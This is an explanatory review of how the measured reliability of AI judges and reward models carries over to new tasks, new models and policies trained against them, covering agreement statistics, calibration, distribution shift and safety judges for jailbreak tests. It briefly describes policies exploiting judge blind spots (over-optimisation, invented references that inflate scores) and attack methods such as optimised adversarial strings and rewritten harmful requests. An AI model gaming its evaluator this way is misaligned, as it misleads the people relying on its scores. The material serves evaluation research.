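# How well the measured reliability of AI judges carries over to new domains, new models and policies trained against them

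## What a judge's measured reliability describes

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. Many judges are ordinary chat models given a written instruction, such as to name the better of two replies. A reward model is a more specialised network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. Developers use judges to rank new models, monitor products already in use, and supply feedback for training other models. They do this mainly to save money. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) puts the price of a trusted label at roughly sixteen times that of a judge score.

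Before relying on a judge, a careful team has people label a sample of answers and counts how often the judge's verdicts match the human labels. The team then usually applies that figure to unlabelled answers, which may come from another subject area, a newer model, or a model trained to score well with that judge. How far the figure still holds for those answers, and how often people need to measure it again, are empirical questions. They are hard to state without a few definitions, because "reliability" covers several quantities that behave differently when the answers change.

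### Checking a judge against people

The basic procedure has changed little since Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human voters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wrote 80 two-turn questions, now known as MT-Bench, and had six chat models answer them. Then they asked 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges of that period often favoured whichever answer came first. If its two verdicts conflicted, the team recorded a tie. Agreement on pairs is the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

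On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time counting ties and 85% of the time counting only clear verdicts. People agreed with one another 63% and 81% of the time on the same two measures. Counting only clear verdicts reduced the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. Both pairs of figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 85% can't tell how many close calls were excluded.

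Reference labels are the labels a team checks a judge against. They usually come from humans, but sometimes from an exact answer key or a stronger model. The answers with reference labels form the calibration set. Some teams deliberately spread this set over the conditions they care about. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect norms of research integrity, three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. The annotators agreed least on covert requests, both with each other and with the judges.

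### Agreement, error rates and calibration

Agreement doesn't distinguish between rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats these mistakes separately. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that it accepts. In the paper's running example, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. If a quarter of a model's answers are good, this judge will accept 45% of all the answers, and half of those it accepts will be bad. False positives matter particularly in training, where every bad answer that the judge accepts earns a reward.

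Judges that return a probability also need a measure of calibration. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are good, and likewise at every other score. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) computes expected calibration error by sorting verdicts into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to bin size. A low error does not make a judge useful. If half of all answers are good, a judge that scores every answer at 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, but its scores do not separate good answers from bad ones.

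Raw agreement also needs a correction for luck. Suppose that 90% of the answers in a calibration set are good. A judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

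In the largest recent audit of this kind, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which seems only partly right, because their raw agreement leaves out ties while their kappa appears to include them. With a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report for such a judge. The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues measured with ties included would give 0.49. The treatment of ties therefore probably accounts for much of the gap, but the advice to report kappa still holds.

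A judge can also be consistently wrong. In the same audit, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same items (a test–retest coefficient of 0.992), but it leaned heavily towards one position in the pair. Psychologists often call this kind of repeatability "reliability", but here the word means how closely a judge's verdicts match the reference labels on a stated set of answers, by a named measure.

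### An average over one mix of answers

Each of these measures is an average over the answers in the calibration set. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of short answers and 60% of long ones. On a set with nine short answers to every long one, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If the proportions are reversed, its accuracy falls to 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of answer is unchanged.

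Real audits have this structure, though the parts rarely appear so clearly. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for task-oriented dialogue systems, checked 2,880 judge decisions by hand and found 94.0% agreement. That figure combines 94.2%, 96.8% and 95.3% on three kinds of decision with 81.6% on a fourth, whether an unprompted action by the system was beneficial. Only 190 of the decisions were of the fourth kind, so they have little effect on the total. For a product whose users care mainly about unprompted help, the relevant figure is 81.6%, which would need confirming because a single author did the checking.

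A judge's measured reliability depends on the difficulty of the comparisons as well as their type. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% on pairs of closely matched models to nearly 100% on pairs where one model was far stronger. A team could therefore raise its judge's measured agreement by adding a few weak models to the comparison.

Chance-corrected agreement also depends on the share of good answers in the test set. If half the answers are good, the earlier judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 agrees with people 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0.60. If 90% are good, agreement rises to 88% but kappa falls to 0.47. Sensitivity and specificity don't change when only the share of good answers changes, but they still depend on which answers are in the set, because sensitivity is an average over the good answers and specificity is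 an average over the bad ones.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) suggests that a team can't predict which answers will be hard for a judge from where its human raters struggle. In ratings of summaries, 74.7% of the items on factual consistency counted as hard for language-model judges and 50.8% as hard for people. For coherence, more items were hard for people (57.3%) than for the models (34.8%).

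### When the mix changes and when a score changes its meaning

In covariate shift, such as the move from mostly short to mostly long answers, the mix of answers changes but the chance that a given answer is good does not. A team that knows its judge's accuracy on short and long answers, and the new proportions of each, can calculate the 63.5% without collecting new labels. Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), it works if the relation between answers and labels stays the same and the calibration set covers the answers that occur in the new setting.

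Under conditional shift, the probability that an answer with a given judge score is good changes. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers that scored 0.8 last month were good. The model has since started adding plausible but invented references, which raise the judge's score, and 55 of 100 answers that score 0.8 this month are good. The distribution of scores may look the same as before. Reweighting the old labels will not reveal the change either, because no answer in the old set had invented references.

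Whether a change counts as covariate shift or conditional shift depends partly on what the team has recorded. For example, among answers with a score of 0.8, short ones might be good 90% of the time and long ones 50%. If the proportion of short answers in this group falls from three quarters to one quarter, the chance that an answer is good falls from 80% to 60%. A team that logged length can treat this as covariate shift and reweight, but a team that looked only at scores would find a conditional shift and need new labels to correct for it.

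A change in the share of good answers can do the same to a plain accept-or-reject verdict. With sensitivity at 0.9 and specificity at 0.7, an accepted answer is good 75% of the time when half of all answers are good, and only 50% of the time when a quarter are. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a correction that relies on sensitivity and specificity alone:

true share of good answers = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

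An experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* supports them on this point. About 51% of the answers in the test data were good, and the researchers varied that share in the calibration set. The correction stayed within 0.007 of the true value on average. A rival method, which learns directly what each score means, was off by 0.14 in one direction when 30% of the calibration answers were good and by 0.14 in the other when 70% were. The correction keeps this advantage only while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

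### What sets off a shift

Four changes affect a judge's measured reliability: a new task, a new response style, a new version of the judge or the judged model, and training a model against the judge.

The audit by Norman and colleagues gives a sense of what a new task can do. Their figures for one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, differ widely between the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the reference labels record | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rank among 21 judges |
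|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Expert preference | 0.841 | 0.465 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 0.664 | 0.283 | 20 |
| RewardBench | Chosen against rejected answer | 0.892 | 0.769 | 17 |

The ranks slightly exaggerate the differences between judges on MT-Bench, where all 21 are within 13.5 points of kappa and a trivial gap moves a judge several places. On JudgeBench they spread over 60 points, so ranking second from last there reflects a real difference. Using a panel of judges does not remove this dependence on the task. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that a panel's majority vote was wrong on 19% of items in one benchmark and 37% in another. The panels also differed in size and membership, so the task may not account for the whole increase in errors.

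Response style can change while the task stays the same. Length is a familiar example. Across the 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only one instruction, and a judge with no preference for long answers may still make more mistakes on them, as the judge in the 95/60 example could.

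Providers sometimes update hosted judge models without notice, so some teams have the current judge repeatedly score an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Changing the judged model can affect a judge's reliability just as much. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two smaller models on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge, was 0.094 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference was smaller on mathematics questions and could be noise. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is also the denominator in the correction above, so at 0.094 an error of one point in the share accepted becomes an error of more than ten points in the estimate. Using one calibration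 for both models in the harder subject gave a high-confidence result that ranked the wrong model higher.

Training against the judge differs from the other three changes because it shifts the policy's outputs towards whatever the judge scores highly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a policy may exploit any difference its judge cannot detect. Good agreement with the labels on a fixed set offers limited protection, since even judges blind to the quality that the labels should record reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. With enough training, the judge's score can keep rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

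### One constant for each annotator

In preference-based training, the model being trained, called the policy, generates two or more answers to each prompt, and a person or a judge marks which is better. Developers fit a reward model to these pairwise labels, typically so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. In other set-ups, a language-model judge grades the answers directly, or the policy trains on the labelled pairs without a reward model. In all of these set-ups, the verdicts help determine which answers the judge will grade next.

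The usual rules for combining labels from several annotators or judges on the same pairs treat each one's reliability as fixed. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model gives each annotator one table of error rates. The simpler "one-coin" model that Li uses gives each judge a single accuracy. Later models, including the one Ba and colleagues use, add a difficulty for each item but keep each judge's parameters constant across items. Item difficulty can account for all judges doing worse on a hard question, but it has trouble representing one judge that has become unreliable on a new style while the others have not.

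If judges err independently and each has a constant accuracy p, the best rule for combining their votes gives each judge a constant weight of log(p/(1 − p)). *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states that this rule is optimal when the accuracies used are the true ones. Under that condition, the gains are considerable. In one simulation in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), accuracy rose from 0.597 with equal weights to 0.726 with learned weights. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies the same rule, also with one accuracy per model, but estimates the accuracies without labels.

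An outdated accuracy figure can make a weighted vote choose the wrong label. Suppose a judge had an accuracy of 0.85 on the calibration set, which gives it a weight of 1.73, but the policy has since changed and the judge is right on only 60% of the current pairs. Its weight should now be 0.41. If two other judges, each still at 0.70 accuracy, both vote against it, their weights of about 0.85 each add up to 1.69, and the first judge narrowly outvotes them. With the correct weight the two would win easily, and they would be right about 78% of the time (assuming independent errors and no prior reason to favour either answer). The outdated weight therefore adds the label that is probably wrong to the training data on every such pair.

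Collecting more labels of the old kind does not help. Li's method shrinks a judge's weight towards zero when labels are scarce, so 85 correct verdicts out of 100 give a weight of 1.68. With 8,500 correct out of 10,000, the weight rises to 1.73. This is closer to the weight that matches the judge's old accuracy, but no closer to 0.41, the appropriate weight for its votes on the current policy's answers.

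## One calibration carried across eight tasks

When a judge's probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, a formula can correct them. If answers scored 0.9 are correct 70% of the time, a team can fit a map that turns 0.9 into 0.7 and apply it to every later score. Fitting the map takes reference labels, so a team may want to fit it once and reuse it on new tasks. Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab tested how well such reuse works in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They also tested a common warning sign, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the shares of correct answers on the old task and the new one.

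The study used 40 questions from each of eight English tasks: school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), two sets of yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), summaries of chats (SAMSum), Python programming (HumanEval) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered all 320. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and scored the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. Automatic rules produced the reference labels, for example by checking whether the last number matched or the program passed its unit tests.

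A transfer is one judge's map, fitted on a source task and applied to a different target task. Eight tasks make 56 ordered pairs, so each judge produces 56 transfers. The eight main judges, open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, produced 448. Four somewhat larger open models added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The researchers then had a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the same questions and ran the main judges on its answers, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

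They split each task's questions into a group of 24 and a group of 16 to keep labels for different purposes separate. On the source task, the 24 were used to fit the map, and the 16 to estimate the share of correct answers and the mean score. On the target task, the 16 were used as the small labelled sample a team might be able to collect, and the 24 were used only for the final test.

### Two maps from score to probability

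The two main maps both work on the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), and use the logistic function σ to turn the result back into a probability:

temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b), with a ≥ 0

Temperature scaling has one parameter, which makes the judge more or less confident. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 stays the same at any temperature. Platt scaling can also move every score up or down. With slope a = 0.5 and intercept b = −1, 0.9 becomes 0.52 and 0.5 becomes 0.27. A downward shift helps on a source task where most answers are wrong, but it also builds that task's low success rate into the scores on the next task. In a fifth of the Platt fits, a was below 0.01, so the fit gave every answer nearly the same probability, roughly the share of correct answers on the source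 task.

Neither map changes the order of the answers if the slope is above zero. A judge can therefore rank answers on a new task as well as before and still give useless probabilities. The researchers evaluated the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Before any correction, the eight main judges averaged 0.414 on the first model's answers, considerably worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by assigning every answer a probability of 0.5.

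### What the accuracy gap implies

Let π be the share of correct answers on a task and μ the mean score after the map, with subscripts s for source and t for target. Overestimates and underestimates cancel when one compares the overall averages π and μ, but not in the calibration error, which averages the size of the miss at each score. The calibration error on the target is therefore at least |π_t − μ_t|. This difference splits into three parts:

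π_t − μ_t = (π_t − π_s) + (π_s − μ_s) + (μ_s − μ_t)

The first part is the accuracy gap, up to its sign. The other two can offset it by at most their own size, so

calibration error on the target ≥ |π_t − π_s| − |μ_t − μ_s| − |π_s − μ_s|

Suppose 70% of the source answers are correct and the judge's mean mapped score is 0.70. On the target, 40% are correct and the mean mapped score is 0.60. Accuracy has fallen by 0.30 but the mean score by only 0.10, so the calibration error is at least 0.20. If the mean score had also fallen by 0.30, to 0.40, the bound would be zero despite the large accuracy gap.

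A small gap isn't reassuring either. The following example extends one from Afrin and Shihab's proof. On every task, the judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.25 and another 100 a score of 0.75.

| Task | Correct among those scored 0.25 | Correct among those scored 0.75 | Correct overall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25 | 75 | 50% | 0 |
| Target A | 25 | 75 | 50% | 0 |
| Target B | 75 | 25 | 50% | 0.5 |
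| Target C | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.25 |

All three targets have an accuracy gap of zero and the same distribution of scores. Target B is an extreme case, because the judge ranks the answers backwards. Target C is easier to imagine in practice. The judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones on the new task, but its scores are as confident as before.

The measured gaps were weak predictors of how much a carried-over Platt map changed the Brier score. Across the 448 main transfers, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second model's answers it was 0.09. The researchers used separate labels for the gap and the test result; sharing labels would have raised the main correlation to 0.44. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers was a better guide. When it was poor, the recalibrated scores also tended to be poor, for both answering models.

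Afrin and Shihab also turned the bound into a test that rejects a carried-over map when its calibration error must exceed a tolerance. To allow for sampling error, the test subtracts 4ε for the source task and 2ε for the target, where ε = √(log(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n), n is the number of labels on the task, K is the number of candidate maps and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels on each task, the total margin is about 2.7. No gap can exceed 1, so the test could never reject a map, and in 2,688 audits of the real data it never did. With 1,024 labels on each task, the margin is still 0.33. In simulated populations built from the judges' records, the test then rejected 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10.

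That 13% is a fair measure of the accuracy gap but underrates audits with 1,024 labels. A team with that many target labels doesn't need to use the source task. It can directly compare the share of correct answers on the target with the mean mapped score there, and the difference is never smaller than the three-part bound. The same reasoning would then subtract only two margins, about 0.11 in total.

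### Repair without new labels

Unlabelled answers from the new task are usually easy to get, but no method can guarantee accurate recalibration from them alone without a further assumption. Suppose all the new answers look alike to the judge and receive the same score. A quarter of them might be correct, or three quarters. The unlabelled data would be identical in both cases, so any method would give the same probability. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 either way, and any other choice would be further off in one of the two cases.

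Importance weighting supplies the missing assumption for covariate shift. It gives each source answer x the weight w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x), which is how much more common such an answer is on the target than on the source. The average loss on the target then equals the weighted average loss on the source:

E_t[loss] = E_s[w(x) · loss]

For example, suppose 80% of the source answers are short and 20% are long, with average Brier losses of 0.10 and 0.30. The target has the reverse proportions, so short answers get a weight of 0.25 and long ones a weight of 4. The weighted source loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.30 = 0.26, which is the true loss on the target, while the unweighted loss is 0.14. A team can fit a map to the weighted losses as though it had labels from the target. As with any importance weighting, this requires that the relation between answers and labels stay the same and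 that the source data cover the target.

In practice a team has to estimate the weights. Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their words and converted its odds into weights. They first tested the method on artificial data where weighting should help. Weighting lowered the Brier score of a Platt map from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as with the exact weights. When they instead changed what the scores meant (conditional shift), every version scored about 0.31.

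On the real tasks, weighting did not change the Brier score, which was 0.362 with and without it. The classifier usually separated the two tasks perfectly, since an arithmetic problem shares few phrases with a request for a Python function, so it found no source questions that resembled the target. After the researchers capped extreme values, the weights were almost equal. The effective sample size, a common check, was 23.9 out of a possible 24, which is normally reassuring but here meant that the weights had almost no effect. The source data did not cover the target, at least when questions were described by their words, and the result does not show whether the relation between answers and labels had stayed the same.

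Another method that needs no target labels assumes that only the share of correct answers changes, while the score distributions of correct and wrong answers each stay the same. It improved the Brier score on artificial data where this assumption held. On the real tasks, its probabilities were worse than the raw scores in 49% of transfers for the first answering model and 59% for the second. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, based on sensitivity and specificity, relies on the same kind of assumption.

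### What sixteen labels bought

The harm rate is the share of transfers in which recalibration worsened the Brier score compared with the judge's raw scores. The table shows the harm rate and the average change in Brier score for the eight main judges. Negative changes are improvements.

| Map | Where its labels came from | Change in Brier, Qwen answers | Harm rate | Change in Brier, Llama answers | Harm rate |
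|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from one source task | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Temperature | 24 from one source task | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Temperature | Seven other tasks pooled | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
| Platt | 16 from the target task | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |
| Temperature | 16 from the target task | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling with 16 target labels and 0.34 for the carried-over Platt map. These differ in the type of map as well as the source of the labels. For Platt scaling alone, target labels cut the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. For temperature scaling they cut it only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. A team with no target labels would have gained most of the benefit by choosing temperature scaling, the simpler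 map.

The benefit is modest. Subtracting 0.171 from the raw score of 0.414 leaves 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 of a judge that always says 0.5. A high temperature pushes every probability towards 0.5 without making the judges more informative, so much of the improvement probably comes from reducing their unwarranted confidence.

Reusing a Platt map from another task was riskier for the stronger judge, which started with less error to correct. The four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at a Brier score of 0.299, and a carried-over map made them worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. A carried-over map worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while a map fitted on 16 labels from the target task improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. These results cover only one strong judge and 56 transfers, but they suggest that the case for fresh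 labels is stronger for the judges that teams would now choose than for the small ones that supply most of the data.

A better Brier score also did not guarantee better decisions. The researchers considered a rule that accepts an answer if its probability is at least 0.5. A Platt map fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below that threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected cost of the decisions rose. Temperature scaling can't cause this problem because it never moves a score across 0.5.

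Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from its results. The 1,176 transfers reuse the same 320 questions, and each final test has only 24 answers, so one answer accounts for 4% of a result. No person labelled any of the data, and for the chat summaries, an overlap rule left 65% of the items to a small checking model of the same family and size as the model that wrote the first set of answers. The judges also saw only the first 300 characters of each answer. A worked arithmetic solution often gives its final number later than that, so some judges may have scored solutions without seeing the final number. This would make the raw scores understate the judges' ability, though it affects the comparison between maps less.

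*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) supports the main finding with a preliminary test on human ratings. It moved fitted corrections between seven benchmarks that use five ordered categories and measured the distance between predicted and actual ratings, so lower scores are better. A learned correction scored 0.473 when trained and tested on the same benchmark and 0.850 when moved to another. A simpler correction that adjusts only the judge's output probabilities did better after the move, scoring 0.732. Similarity between the tasks seemed to matter. A correction moved from the fluency of news summaries to their factual consistency with almost no loss, while corrections trained on chat data made several summary ratings worse.

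### Ranges with a guarantee

Some researchers use a range instead of a single probability. Conformal prediction builds ranges that contain the human score at a chosen rate. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes a simple version for judges that score from 1 to 5. A team takes n answers with human scores, records how far the judge's score was from the human score on each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. It then picks the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. With 99 answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th error. If that error is one point, a judge score of 4 becomes the range 3 to 5. Ranges built this way will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average.

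The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means roughly that shuffling the new answers in with the calibration answers would make no detectable difference. A new task breaks this condition. *CS-WCP* (2026), a companion paper to the study of accuracy gaps, with some of the same authors, notes that exact importance weights restore the guarantee under covariate shift. However, estimating those weights from text runs into the same difficulty as before.

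*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a way around it. The researchers argue that the full text of an answer contains too much detail to match between settings, and that most of this detail is irrelevant to whether the judge errs. Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference, converts each input into a structured state Z, chosen to explain the judge's errors, then uses only Z to estimate the weights and build the ranges. Two tasks with no vocabulary in common could still overlap in Z. For instance, if Z recorded only an answer's length and number of claims, many arithmetic solutions would have counterparts among the summaries.

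The researchers prove that the coverage guarantee holds again when stated in terms of Z. They tested the method under changes in topic, the model being evaluated and the policy producing the responses, and report that its coverage was closer to the intended level and more stable than that of the alternatives. The abstract gives no coverage percentages or range widths. The widths matter because a range spanning the whole scale, from 1 to 5, always contains the human score.

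The theory also assumes that answers with the same Z carry the same risk of judge error in the old and new settings. If a model starts to invent references and Z has no entry for references, the ranges will miss too often. A team can't rule this out from unlabelled answers, for the same reason it can't recalibrate a probability from them. A compact Z makes overlap easier to achieve than matching on words does, but it leaves more ways for the assumption to fail. The positive results on three kinds of shift suggest that the trade can be worthwhile, but a team still needs some target labels to check it.

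### Agreement with experts in medicine, law and many languages

Automatic labels suit questions with a right answer, but AI judges of professional writing have to be checked against experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, against clinicians' judgments collected at a German university hospital on four kinds of document. It measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The ranges below run from the worst to the best combination of judge and prompt.

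| Documents | What the judge did | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of nursing records | Scored each criterion | 0.69–0.86 |
| Summaries of medical reports | Scored each criterion | 0.62–0.87 |
| Letters to cancer patients | Flagged errors | 0.52–0.88 |
| Discharge summaries | Chose the better of two | 0.20–0.50 |

The results for discharge summaries stand out, but Pakull and colleagues used only one judging format for each kind of document, so either the documents or the format could explain the difference. The clinicians also agreed with each other less on discharge summaries than on reports or letters.

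The two sets of summaries are easier to compare because the judges scored both in the same way. When judging whether a summary was succinct, they were off by 1.05 to 1.40 points on a five-point scale for medical reports and by 0.31 to 0.65 for nursing records. The judge gpt-oss-120b, with worked examples in its prompt, rated the usefulness of report summaries 0.54 points too high on average and that of nursing summaries 0.21 points too low. A hospital that corrected the first error by subtracting 0.54 from every score would increase the second to 0.75. Afrin and Shihab studied the same kind of failure, but here it occurs with expert labels, a larger judge and two tasks from the same hospital.

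Other medical studies vary about as widely. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning such as diagnosis. The lower figures are partly due to questions without a settled answer, since physicians' agreement with one another on the complex tasks was only 0.57 to 0.73. The choice of human reference can matter as much as the task. A second review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

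The range is wider still in law. *SoK* (2026), a survey of studies on grading legal answers, lists agreement near or below zero for a German criminal-law assignment and a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 on an American legal research benchmark, where the comparable figure for attorneys was 0.64. One legal result is therefore a poor guide to another, but the reason is unclear because the studies used different judges, rubrics and measures.

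The evidence on languages is mixed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which the average kappa between people and AI judges was 0.49 for choosing between two answers and 0.31 for scoring one at a time, with significantly lower agreement in Bengali and Odia. Choosing between two answers was the better format in that study but the worst in the German hospital, which is some reason to doubt that format alone explains the poor results on discharge summaries.

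*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, points the other way. The average score of three judges correlated with the average score of three people at 0.80 in the languages with the most training data, 0.77 in the middle tier and 0.78 in the languages with the least. Averaging removes some of the noise that a single judge would show. The correlation for a tier also would not change if the judges scored every answer in it a point too high, so the result is better evidence that rankings carry over between languages than that calibrated scores do.

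## Safety judges applied to answers unlike their validation data

A fitted map can correct a judge's probabilities, but it can't fix a failure to rank good answers above bad ones, which is a problem some safety judges have. A safety judge receives a harmful request and a model's answer, and decides whether the model complied. Researchers use such judges to test models against adversarial prompts, inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. They usually publish an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge flagged an answer. A false positive here is a harmless answer that the judge flags as harmful.

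Safety judges tend to score well in validation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on the same human-labelled answers, and the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark was right on 88.3% of one set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested the same classifier on other answers and found accuracies as low as 45%.

### Labels for 6,642 answers

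Schwinn and colleagues used five methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B). One method repeated the plain request many times. Two added an optimised string of text, and one of these used feedback from a judge. The fourth tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, and the fifth had a second model rewrite the request.

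The team labelled 2,370 answers itself and collected 4,272 more labels through the annotation company Labelbox, whose labellers first had to pass a ten-item quiz. A manual review of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful. The scale ran from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. Other definitions give different labels. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) applied a correctness test to answers that several data sets list as successful jailbreaks, and a substantial share failed it.

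The four judges tested were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. People labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had scored above 0.5 for harmfulness, yet they found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper reports 78%, but its counts, and its remark that higher harm ratings were rarer, support the lower figure.) The team then balanced the data so that every pairing of model and method had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This left 2,746 answers, on which a judge that guesses would be right half the time.

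### Rankings close to chance

Accuracy depended on the combination of model and method. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and as much as 58% for the larger Gemma. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

Low accuracy might only mean that a judge's threshold is in the wrong place, so the researchers also computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5. On Llama's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for strings optimised with a judge's feedback to 0.64 for strings optimised without it. The other judges' curves also tended to be near chance,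 although Qwen's answers were easier to judge than Llama's.

For categories of harm, the researchers report accuracy instead of AUROC, and it varied between categories and between individual requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) examines differences between categories in more detail, though without human labels. Six judges assessed the same answers in English and five machine translations. If the translations kept the meaning, a judge that changes its verdict between languages must be wrong in at least one of them. The paper measures consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether answers were safe, its alpha across languages was 0.80 for violence and other overt harms but 0.46 for regulated advice and automated decisions. In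 the latter categories, Command A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because nearly all its verdicts were the same.

Schwinn and colleagues also compared judge scores with the full five-point human ratings. For Llama's answers, they found no consistent relation between individual judges' scores and the human ratings, and no clear correlation after averaging the judges' scores. Averaging cancels independent errors, but these judges often failed on the same answers. Three judges were right on 51% to 59% of all answers, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that every other judge got wrong.

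Agreement between judges was therefore a poor sign of accuracy. The researchers measured it as one minus the entropy of the vote:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

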